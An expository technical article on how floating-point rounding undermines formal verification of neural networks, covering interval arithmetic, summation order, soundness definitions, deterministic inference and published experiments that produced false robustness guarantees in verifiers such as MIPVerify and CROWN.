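# Floating-point rounding error in the formal verification of neural networks, and abstraction-refinement for sigmoid networks

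## Verifying a network, and the numbers it computes with

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves within stated limits for every input in some region. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Engineers want such proofs where a wrong output would have serious consequences. One much-studied case is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which should turn the aircraft right whenever an intruder approaches from the left.

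A proof of this kind is usually about a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs on a chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. The difference is usually tiny, but it is sometimes enough to make a proved statement false for the running program.

### Networks and properties

A feed-forward network computes in layers, each of which takes a vector of numbers from the layer before it and hands a new vector on. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

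z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i).

The layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a vector of biases b_i, and applies an activation function σ_i, usually to each component separately. Training fixes the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed. The activation function is what keeps a stack of layers from collapsing into a single linear map plus a constant. Many networks use the ReLU, max(0, x). An older choice, and the harder one to verify, is the sigmoid:

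sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, passing through 1/2 at x = 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines the whole network as a function from real vectors to real vectors, as nearly everyone in the field does. This function is the real-arithmetic network. The floating-point network performs the same operations in the same order and rounds after each one.

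A neural network can't be proved fully correct, as Albarghouthi points out, because nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise, say, a cat. Verification therefore aims at partial properties, nearly all of which have the form "if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y". In an output-range property, Y is a range of permitted outputs. Adversarial robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change a classifier's answer, has the same form. Here X is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of some reference input, and Y is the set of output vectors in which the right class has the highest score.

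The two are closer than they look. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append one more layer to the classifier, which subtracts each rival's score from the score of the right class. Robustness then asks that none of these differences fall below zero, which is an output-range property. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, likewise obtain both from a single problem, that of finding the lowest and highest value which a function of the outputs can take over a set of inputs. So a range property on a very small network loses little that matters. Here is one with a single input, two hidden neurons and a single output:

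y = sigmoid(2x) − sigmoid(x), for x in [−1, 1], with the property y ≤ 0.16.

The hidden layer has weights 2 and 1, the output layer has weights 1 and −1, and there are no biases. In real arithmetic, the slope of y falls from 0.25 at x = 0 to about 0.013 at x = 1 but stays positive. Because y is an odd function, its slope is also positive on the left half of the interval. So y is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.8808 − 0.7311 = 0.1497. The property therefore holds for the real-arithmetic network, with a margin of 0.0103 between the maximum output and the limit.

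### Verifiers and interval arithmetic

A verifier is a program that receives the network, X and Y, and answers that the property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is unknown. It is sound if the property really does hold whenever the verifier reports so. It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. (Some definitions of completeness ask for more. Liu and colleagues also require that a complete solver never answer "unknown" and never report a violation that isn't there.)

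It is easy to make a verifier either sound or complete, but hard to make it both. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a plain search for counterexamples becomes complete if it reports "true" whenever it finds none, since a true property has no counterexamples. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, and in practice networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness and compute a set of outputs that is too large but certain to contain the true ones.

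The simplest way to do that is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval that must contain it and each operation by a rule on the endpoints:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- g([a, b]) = [g(a), g(b)] for any increasing function g, such as the sigmoid

In the running example, x lies in [−1, 1], so 2x lies in [−2, 2], sigmoid(2x) in [0.1192, 0.8808], and sigmoid(x) in [0.2689, 0.7311]. Subtracting these intervals gives y in [−0.6119, 0.6119], which is correct but about four times too wide. The upper end pairs sigmoid(2x) at x = 1 with sigmoid(x) at x = −1, which no single input can produce, because the subtraction rule does not account for both terms depending on the same x. Since 0.6119 exceeds 0.16, a verifier that used only this calculation would return "unknown" for a property that is true.

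### Floating-point numbers

A binary floating-point number is a signed integer of limited length times a power of two, ±m × 2^e. The integer m is the significand, and its maximum length in bits, p, is the format's precision. Higham (2020) stresses in *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* that these numbers are unevenly spaced. The gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two, so the relative spacing stays roughly constant. With p = 4, for instance, the numbers between 1/2 and 1 are 1/16 apart, and those between 1 and 2 are 1/8 apart.

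A real number that falls between two neighbours has to go to one of them. The usual rule, round to nearest, picks the closer one and breaks a tie in favour of the neighbour whose last digit is even. Writing fl(x) for the rounded value, this gives

fl(x) = x(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u and u = 2^−p.

The number u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can introduce. IEEE 754, the standard behind most floating-point hardware, requires the computed result of every addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to equal the exact result, rounded once. According to Higham, in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*, the standard recommends the same for exponentials, such as the one in a sigmoid, but does not require it.

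The relative bound also fails at both ends of a format's range. A result too large for the format overflows. In IEEE arithmetic it becomes infinity, while a format without infinities returns either its largest finite number (saturation) or NaN ("not a number"). Subnormals lie between zero and the smallest number with a full-length significand. Their spacing is fixed, so they have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero. Rounding to a subnormal can therefore cause a large relative error, but the absolute error is still at most half the smallest subnormal.

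| Format | p | u = 2^−p | Largest finite number | Smallest positive subnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 2^−53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−16 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 4.9 × 10^−324 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^−24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^−8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 |
| float16 | 11 | 2^−11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^−4 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10^−8 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2^−8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−3 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^−41, where supported |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2^−4 = 0.0625 | 448 | 2^−9 ≈ 0.002 |

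Other documents often list 52, 23 or 3 bits for float64, float32 and E4M3, one fewer than p, because they count only the stored significand bits. The leading bit of a normal number is always 1, so it isn't stored. UW PLSE's *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025) gives the rule p = total bits − exponent bits, which for E4M3 is 8 − 4 = 4. Float32 is the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine-learning libraries, but specialised accelerators may favour bfloat16 or FP8.

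Rounding also makes addition non-associative, which matters more for verification than the size of any one error. In float64, adding 2^53, 1 and −2^53 from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 lies midway between the neighbours 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the tie goes to 2^53. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. Szász and colleagues use this example, which can be adapted to any format. In E4M3 it becomes 16 + 1 − 16, because 17 falls halfway between 16 and 18. Each neuron of a large network computes a long floating-point sum, and the person verifying the network often can't know the order in which the hardware will add the terms.

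### The example in eight bits

We now run the small network in E4M3 and assume that each operation, including the sigmoid, returns its exact result rounded once to the nearest E4M3 number. The input is x = 0.875, which E4M3 represents exactly.

| Operation | Exact result | E4M3 neighbours | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 0.875 | 1.75 | none needed | 1.75 |
| sigmoid(1.75) | 0.8520 | 0.8125 and 0.875 | 0.875 |
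| sigmoid(0.875) | 0.7058 | 0.6875 and 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| 0.875 − 0.6875 | 0.1875 | none needed | 0.1875 |

The output is 0.1875, so the property y ≤ 0.16 fails. The real-arithmetic network gives 0.1462 at the same input. Only two of the four operations introduced a rounding error, and each relative error is under 3 per cent, less than half of u. But one sigmoid value was rounded up by 0.0230 and the other down by 0.0183, and the subtraction added these errors together while cancelling most of the sigmoid values themselves. The deviation, which is the difference between the two networks' outputs at the same input, is 0.0413, four times the margin of the real-arithmetic proof.

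E4M3 has only 113 distinct numbers in [−1, 1], so one can check them all. The property fails at two of them, 0.875 and 0.9375. It holds at x = 1, where the real-arithmetic network comes closest to the limit, because the E4M3 network returns 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125 there. Checking only that input would have missed the failures. Enumeration does not scale, because float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers in the same interval and a second input squares that count.

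The *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* by Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), which standardises E4M3, covers the encoding and the conversion from wider formats but not arithmetic, so it does not settle whether the rounding rule used here is realistic. In the earlier proposal of the format, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* by Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), operations on FP8 inputs are expected to produce outputs in a wider format, which software may then convert back. Whether the property holds depends on which values are converted. If the whole example runs in float32 and only the final y is converted to E4M3, the output never exceeds 0.15625 and the property holds. If software also stores the two sigmoid values in E4M3, the property fails again, because those two roundings caused the original failure. The 2022 proposal recommends storing such intermediate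 values (activations) in E4M3.

The IEEE's P3109 working group is drafting a standard that defines arithmetic for such small formats. *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*, by Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026), explains that the draft defines an operation by decoding its operands to real numbers, using only real arithmetic on them, and then converting the result back to the format. This matches the rule in the example. The June 2026 version, IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), is still an unapproved draft.

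Wider formats reduce the problem but do not remove it. Manino and colleagues give a float32 example with the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. SoftSign never decreases over the reals, but in float32 it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and drops to 0.93749994 at an input about 0.000003 larger, because adding 1 rounds the denominator up. A valid proof that SoftSign is non-decreasing over the reals therefore does not hold for the float32 code.

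### Two places where rounding enters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of rounding. One happens when the network runs, as in the table above. The other happens in the verifier's own computation, since a verifier is also a numerical program. If the verifier rounds an upper bound of 0.16000001 down to 0.16, it may declare a property proved that is false even for the network in real arithmetic.

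Methods for handling the verifier's own rounding error are well understood. An interval verifier can use IEEE 754's directed rounding modes to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the intervals slightly wider but ensures that they contain every value they should. Exact rational arithmetic also works, but it is slower. Either method makes the verifier sound for the real-arithmetic network.

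Neither remedy removes the rounding in the network. Suppose an interval verifier runs in float64 with outward rounding and examines the single input x = 0.875. It returns an interval less than 10^−15 wide around 0.1462 and reports that the property holds there. This is correct for the real-arithmetic network, but the E4M3 network still outputs 0.1875. Szász and colleagues stress that even a verifier with unlimited precision verifies the theoretical model, unless the deployed network has unlimited precision too. A claim that a verifier is sound should therefore specify the network it applies to, but much of the literature leaves this unstated or assumes an answer. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe every method in their survey as sound, define the network over real vectors, and list floating-point arithmetic among the topics they do not cover. Researchers have since published cases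 in which a property was reported as proved but the deployed network, an image classifier in ordinary float32, violates it.

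## Deciding which computation the proof is about

Anyone who wants a proof about a deployed network must first choose which computation the proof describes. It can be the network evaluated in real arithmetic, one floating-point execution fixed down to the order of its additions, or every execution the deployment allows.

The choice of computation can change the verdict. In the running example, the property holds in real arithmetic, but whether it holds in E4M3 depends on which values the program converts. If a deployment allows any execution that violates the property, the property fails for that deployment.

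### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the real-arithmetic network with parameters θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the same network deployed in an environment E. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in that order. Some environments return different outputs on different runs, so r(x; θ, E) is in general a set, containing every output that has a non-zero probability at x. After the extra layer that subtracts the rivals' scores, robustness of the deployed network means

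z ≥ 0 for every x in D ∩ X and every z in r(x; θ, E),

where D is the region around the reference input and X is the set of inputs that the format can represent. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of f, and practically sound if everything it proves is true of r.

The robustness of f does not imply that of r, or vice versa. The format may not represent θ exactly. The region D contains real inputs that the program can never receive, and violations at those inputs do no harm in deployment. Rounding can also turn a slightly negative output into zero, so the deployed network satisfies a property that the real-arithmetic network violates.

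Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this discrepancy the implementation gap in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They point out that most publications in the field assume that a guarantee about the verified model file extends to the program that runs. The gap also produces false alarms. On some benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, real-arithmetic verifiers have returned counterexamples that do not hold for the floating-point network.

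### Known and unknown summation orders

The main obstacle to practical soundness is the summation order. A binary tree can represent the order, with the terms at the leaves and one rounded addition at each inner node. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines the order for n terms as a list of n − 1 pairs, each giving the next two numbers to add. There are three different trees for three terms and more than 34 million for ten.

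Szász and colleagues study the simplest case, a sum of constants, each of which the format represents exactly. Every neuron computes a sum, so any problem that arises here can also arise in a network.

With a known order, interval arithmetic works (their Proposition 6.1). The verifier follows the program's tree in the program's number format, with outward rounding. Suppose that at some node the program adds x and y, and the verifier's intervals [a, b] and [c, d] contain them. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so

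round-down(a + c) ≤ fl(x + y) ≤ round-up(b + d).

Repeating this from the leaves to the root shows that the final interval contains the program's floating-point output and the exact real-arithmetic sum, so a single calculation covers both.

The guarantee no longer holds if the program uses a different tree (Proposition 6.2). Let ω be the number at which the spacing between consecutive floating-point numbers becomes 2, which is 16 in E4M3, 2^24 in float32 and 2^53 in float64. Under round to nearest, ω + 1 rounds to ω. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + ω returns the zero-width interval [ω + 2, ω + 2], while a program that computes (ω + 1) + 1 rounds away each 1 and returns ω. In E4M3, the verifier would report a sum of exactly 18 while the program returns 16. Outward rounding can't help, because every step of the verifier's computation is exact.

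An alternative is to run the interval calculation in the order that gives the smallest output, but sorting the terms doesn't reliably find that order (Proposition 6.3). In the example above, adding the largest term first gave the smallest result. But for the terms ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding the largest first gives ω + 6, and adding the smallest first gives ω + 4. Finding the extreme order is suspected to be NP-hard in general. Kao and Wang proved in 2000 that a closely related problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the terms have mixed signs. More elaborate verifiers, which carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals, have the same limitation. On a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic, in some cases with slightly wider intervals.

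Common libraries use summation methods other than a plain left-to-right loop. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs the order that NumPy 1.26.4, a numerical library for Python, uses on an Apple M3 Max. Within a block of 128 numbers, NumPy keeps eight separate running totals. Python's built-in sum() carries a correction term alongside the total, according to *Automatic Verification of Floating-Point Accumulation Networks* (2025). It therefore returns 1 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, where a plain loop returns 0. To verify one fixed execution, an engineer has to establish the order for the particular library and machine. Tools such as FPRev can infer this order from compiled code.

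### Networks that expose the difference

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues started from a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They made its answers depend on a sum of constants that has nothing to do with the image. If the sum comes out at its expected value, the classifier works normally, and if not, it names the wrong digit. They used these sums:

- **Precision:** ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 2^24. This equals 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.
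- **Order1:** four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, with the whole block repeated 15 times. From left to right this gives 0, because every 1 disappears. Many other orders give something between 1 and 15.
- **Order2:** 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, then −ω. From left to right this gives 2, but it gives 0 if ω comes early enough to swallow the small terms.
- **Order3:** 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. From left to right this gives 512. Few orders give 0, since ω has to come first or second.

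One version of the precision network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and a mirrored version did the reverse. The table gives the order networks' accuracy in two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux. Batch size is the number of inputs the program processes together.

| Network | Batch size | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
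|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order1 | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Order2 | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Order2 | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Order3 | 1 or 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

For Order1 on a GPU, changing the batch size alone turned a network that is nearly always wrong into one that is nearly always right.

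The paper then tests eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them, because each network has some possible execution that misclassifies them. All ten configurations passed on Order1, where interval arithmetic from left to right happens to cover the bad outputs. Four passed on Order2, and none passed on the precision network or Order3. MIPVerify, for instance, certified 97 of the 100 images as robust on both, the same number as for the unmodified classifier.

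I would not read the two failures in the same way.

The precision network gets nearly everything wrong in an ordinary deployment, so its certificates are false for a program people could well be running. Order3 behaved normally in all eight environments tested, and its certificates are false only if the proof must cover every order. All of these networks are artificial, with weights so large that the authors call them obvious to detect. The experiment shows that the tested verifiers guarantee nothing about the deployed program, but it does not measure how often an ordinary network violates its certificate.

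### A bound that holds for every order

Szász and colleagues don't propose a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment. But it need not assume anything about the order in which terms are added, because classical error analysis bounds the difference between the computed and exact sums using only the number of terms, their absolute values and the unit roundoff. Murray builds a certifier on a bound of this kind.

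For 1 + 1 + 16 in E4M3, the error is at most ((1 + u)² − 1) × 18 ≈ 2.3. The exact sum is 18, so the output lies between 15.7 and 20.3, which includes both 18 and the 16 that interval arithmetic missed. For the Order3 sum in float32, the exact value is 512 and the error bound is about 1,026. The resulting range includes 0, so a verifier using this bound would not certify the network.

The bound is loose because it allows for every rounding error being as large as possible and in the same direction. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of individual operations in transformers, the networks behind language models, on four types of GPU and found them 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. Measurements can't replace the bound in a proof, since an untested input may produce larger errors. A loose bound does no harm where the margin is large, but in float16 Murray's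 certifier could not certify a single input.

The bound covers every order of adding the same products, but not algorithms that compute different products, such as convolution routines that use the Winograd algorithm or a Fourier transform. Those routines need their own error analysis. Murray leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels to future work.

### Making the deployment repeatable

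An operator can try to make the deployment use a single order of summation, so that the proof doesn't have to cover every order. Most recent work on this concerns language-model servers, which group incoming requests into batches of varying size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a kernel (the GPU program for a single operation) can be deterministic in isolation and still give different results in different batches, because the library splits up the sum differently for each batch size. *CoRun* (2026) defines a batch-invariant kernel as one that returns the same result for a token (a small unit of text) whatever the batch size and the token's position in the batch.

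Thinking Machines Lab introduced this approach in 2025, and two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), it reduced throughput by 56% when a single request in the batch required determinism. *CoRun* offers a method with less overhead that pads every batch to the same shape, so most of the standard kernels can still be used.

Despite their names, these modes don't yet always produce identical outputs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of vLLM and SGLang bit by bit on one type of GPU. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category, and one of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. The paper's own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has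 a machine-checked proof of determinism, which assumes that the GPU compiler is correct. This is some evidence against the view of Yao and colleagues that parallel execution reorders operations even with software determinism switched on, at least where the hardware and the kernels stay fixed.

*DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, implementation and device stay the same. Repeatable results can still be wrong, since the definition of determinism used by Qin and colleagues requires equal outputs but doesn't specify their values. For verification, determinism reduces the set r(x; θ, E) to a single output, but the verifier must still follow the order that produces this output or use a bound that covers every order.

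Exact accumulation makes the sum independent of the order of addition. The hardware or software adds all the terms in an accumulator wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding, then rounds once at the end, so 1 + 1 + ω is ω + 2 in any order. *CertiSum* (2026), a system for training networks in a 4-bit format, relies on the correctly rounded sum being unique, so every order and every machine must produce the same bits.

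### What the standard file formats specify

Verifiers usually read the network from a file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models, and the property from a file in the query language VNN-LIB. Neither file contains enough information to determine a floating-point execution. ONNX does not specify the order of operations, and Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation described the convolution operator in a single sentence with no mathematical definition.

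They list several other causes of variation in a trained network: parallel execution, automatic selection of algorithms, fusion of layers at run time, rounding in the mathematical library, and low-level details such as how the code avoids overflow in a softmax. PyTorch and Keras have settings that fix the choice of algorithm, but the ONNX runtime does not. They cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy between platforms and a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline as evidence that the effects matter. The first figure comes from repeating a training run and the second includes camera noise, so neither isolates the effect of rounding in a finished network.

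Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB improves on earlier versions by requiring each query to declare its number types (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). Here is the running example. The last line asserts a violation of the property, so the property holds if the solver finds that no input satisfies all three assertions.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
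(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.16))
```

The type `real` explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers, on the understanding that the answer may be false for the program. The type `float32` does not allow this. It also makes it unclear whether the limit, 0.16, is a valid constant, because 0.16 has no exact binary representation and VNN-LIB lets the model format determine which constants count as float32 values.

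Declaring `float32` still doesn't settle the summation order. VNN-LIB takes the meaning of the network from ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 is writing a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX meant for safety-related systems, but Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date. For now, whoever commissions the proof has to supply missing details, such as the summation order, separately.

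### What to write down

For a proof about the real-arithmetic network, it is enough to record the exact values of the weights, the input region and the limit, together with a statement that the result does not cover rounding in the deployed program. The other two choices require more:

| Fact | For one fixed execution | For every allowed execution |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Format of the inputs, weights and each stored intermediate value | All permitted formats |
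| Accumulation format | Format that holds each running total | Lowest permitted precision |
| Summation order | Complete tree for every sum | Any restriction on the order, or none |
| Fused operations | Which operations share a single rounding | Which fusions the software may apply |
| Subnormals | Whether the system keeps them or replaces them with zero | Both, unless the operator can exclude one |
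| Mathematical library | Name, version and code of each function | Largest error of each function |
| Batch size | Exact size, including any padding | Permitted range, and the algorithms it can trigger |
| Hardware | Device, driver and library versions | All permitted devices and their rounding rules |

Small examples in E4M3 show why some of the less obvious entries belong there. The sum 16 + 1 − 16 gives 0 if the running total is in E4M3 but 1 if it is in float32, even when the inputs and output are E4M3 numbers in both cases. A fused multiply-add computes a product and a sum with one rounding instead of two. For 1.125 × 1.125 − 1.25, separate operations give 0 because the product rounds to 1.25, while a fused operation gives 0.015625. Murray avoided running test models through TensorFlow because its float32 code replaces subnormals with zero.

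The most explicit way to specify one execution is to write the network as a program. Manino and colleagues do this in C, with the property and the required libraries in the same file. Because the C standard leaves the results of functions such as the exponential to the implementation, they also tried adding the code of two specific mathematical libraries. The compiler settings should also be recorded, because some allow the compiler to fuse or reorder operations.

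Most of the table does not matter for the running example. The example's only sum has two terms, so it has only one possible order, whatever the batch size. Multiplying by 2, 1 or −1 is exact, so fusing a multiplication with the subtraction does not change the result. Replacing subnormals with zero affects only values close to zero, where y is far below the limit. The verdict therefore depends on the format in which the program stores the two sigmoid values and on how its library computes them. Specifying only that the network runs in E4M3 fixes neither, so it does not determine the verdict.

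## How rounding produces false guarantees

A false guarantee is a property that a verifier reports as proved but the deployed network violates. Researchers have produced false guarantees from several verifiers, including one that does all its own arithmetic exactly. For ordinary float32 networks, they found false guarantees in cases that the verifier could only just prove, so tests of whether a guarantee holds when the network runs should start with those cases.

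### Testing at the edge of a proof

The property y ≤ 0.16 holds for the running example in float32 if the program returns each sigmoid correctly rounded. For x between 0 and 1, both sigmoid values lie between 1/2 and 1, where float32 numbers are 2^−24 apart. Each rounding moves a value by at most half that distance, and the subtraction is exact, so the output deviates by at most 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. The margin of 0.0103 is more than 170,000 times as large. For negative x, the output is never positive, so the property holds there too.

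If the limit is lowered to 0.14973852, the property still holds for the real-arithmetic network, whose maximum is 0.14973850, with a margin of about 2 × 10^−8. At x = 1 the float32 network returns 0.14973849, which is within the limit. But at x = 1 − 2^−24, the next float32 number down, sigmoid(2x) rounds up and sigmoid(x) rounds down, so the network returns 0.14973855. This exceeds the limit, so a real-arithmetic proof of the property is a false guarantee for the float32 network.

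The same test works on larger networks:

1. Find a case that the verifier only just proves, by adjusting the limit, the region or the reference input.
2. Find the input in the region where the real-arithmetic network comes closest to a violation.
3. Run the deployed program on that input and on many of its floating-point neighbours.
4. Confirm in exact arithmetic that any violating input really lies in the region, and that the program's output really breaks the property.

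If the search finds nothing, the guarantee may still be false.

The last step needs a rule for borderline cases, and VNN-COMP has changed its rule. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10^−6, because they had seen the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the drawback of a tolerance is that one tool can prove the original property while another returns a counterexample to the loosened one, and both answers count as correct.

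Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly in the region, and a fixed version of the ONNX runtime computes the output. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers concede that no such rule makes validity independent of the implementation when an output is this close to the limit. Testing a single deployed program is easier because only that program's output matters.

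### Images at the verified distance

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran a search of this kind against MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a solver, in this case Gurobi, which works in float64. They used two small networks, one that classified MNIST digits and one that classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The property to be verified was that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 (MNIST) or 2/255 (CIFAR-10) does not alter the network's answer.

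The attack started from an image that MIPVerify could only just prove robust. To get one, it darkened a test image by multiplying every pixel by a factor α, chosen so that the proof succeeded at α but failed at a factor less than 10^−7 smaller. The darkened image therefore lies almost exactly at the verified distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. MIPVerify also supplied the image, within that distance of the darkened one, for which the correct class had the smallest lead. From there, the attack made random pixel changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 and kept those that reduced the lead in the deployed program.

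They tried 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of convolution. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to a false guarantee.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

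There were 82 successes in 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases, the program already misclassified the image the verifier supplied, before any random changes.

The success rate of about 26% depends mainly on how close to the boundary the search could start. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class initially led by less than 8.3 × 10^−7 in the deployed program. Most failures began with a larger lead, because the solver had timed out or because its arithmetic differed from the program's. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary test images have false guarantees.

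Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes linear bounds on the network's outputs. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove robustness so close to the boundary, which happens to give some protection against rounding error.

That protection fails when an attacker can choose the network. CROWN merges certain layers before bounding them, but the deployed program evaluates them one at a time, so the two calculations round differently. CROWN produced a robustness proof for a small network built to exploit this difference, but the network violated the proven guarantee on all five implementations.

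Verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, say 0.1 per pixel for a claim of 0.09999, is not a safe fix, according to the paper. Nobody has shown that the rounding error is smaller than the difference, and an attacker can magnify the error by rescaling the network's scores.

### Rounding inside the verifier

In the MIPVerify experiment, both the solver and the network rounded, so either could cause a false guarantee. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit the solver's rounding with sums like ω + 1 − ω, where ω is large. The deployed network adds the terms in an order that preserves the 1, so here it agrees with real arithmetic. The solver loses the 1, which makes MIPVerify's answer wrong even for the real-arithmetic network.

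The simplest version fooled MIPVerify with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, in all 8,500 parameter settings tested. The researchers then used the same mechanism to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, so that a small change to the image changes the classifier's answer. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original classifier. The true figure for the backdoored classifier was 100%. Szász and colleagues later used the deployment environment as the trigger instead of the image.

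Preliminary tests on other verifiers gave mixed results. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, did not give a false guarantee for the simple network. Nnenum wrongly classified 180 of 980 backdoored cases as safe, and RefinePoly did so for 33 of 980. RefinePoly's errors are notable because it combines an optimisation solver with DeepPoly, a method designed to be sound for floating-point networks.

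Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against the backdoor. Randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. About half of such changes disable the backdoor, and in a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the images. The defence is specific to this construction, and the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

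Some verifiers report a certified radius, the distance within which the answer can't change, instead of a yes or no. For a linear classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

which is the distance from x to the decision boundary. If rounding makes the computed radius larger than R, the certified region extends past the boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched this excess for misclassified inputs by moving straight towards the boundary and then trying floating-point neighbours.

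The distance between two inputs is itself a rounded calculation, so success was judged by two criteria. The weaker one uses the distance computed in ordinary floating point, which may be too small. The stronger one requires an upper bound on the true distance to lie within the computed radius.

| Classifier | Success, weaker criterion | Success, stronger criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
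| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| ReLU network for MNIST, optimisation-based verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| ReLU network for two MNIST digits, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

The large drop between the columns suggests that many of the successes under the weaker criterion depend on how the distance was measured. The researchers did not test any neural networks against the stronger criterion.

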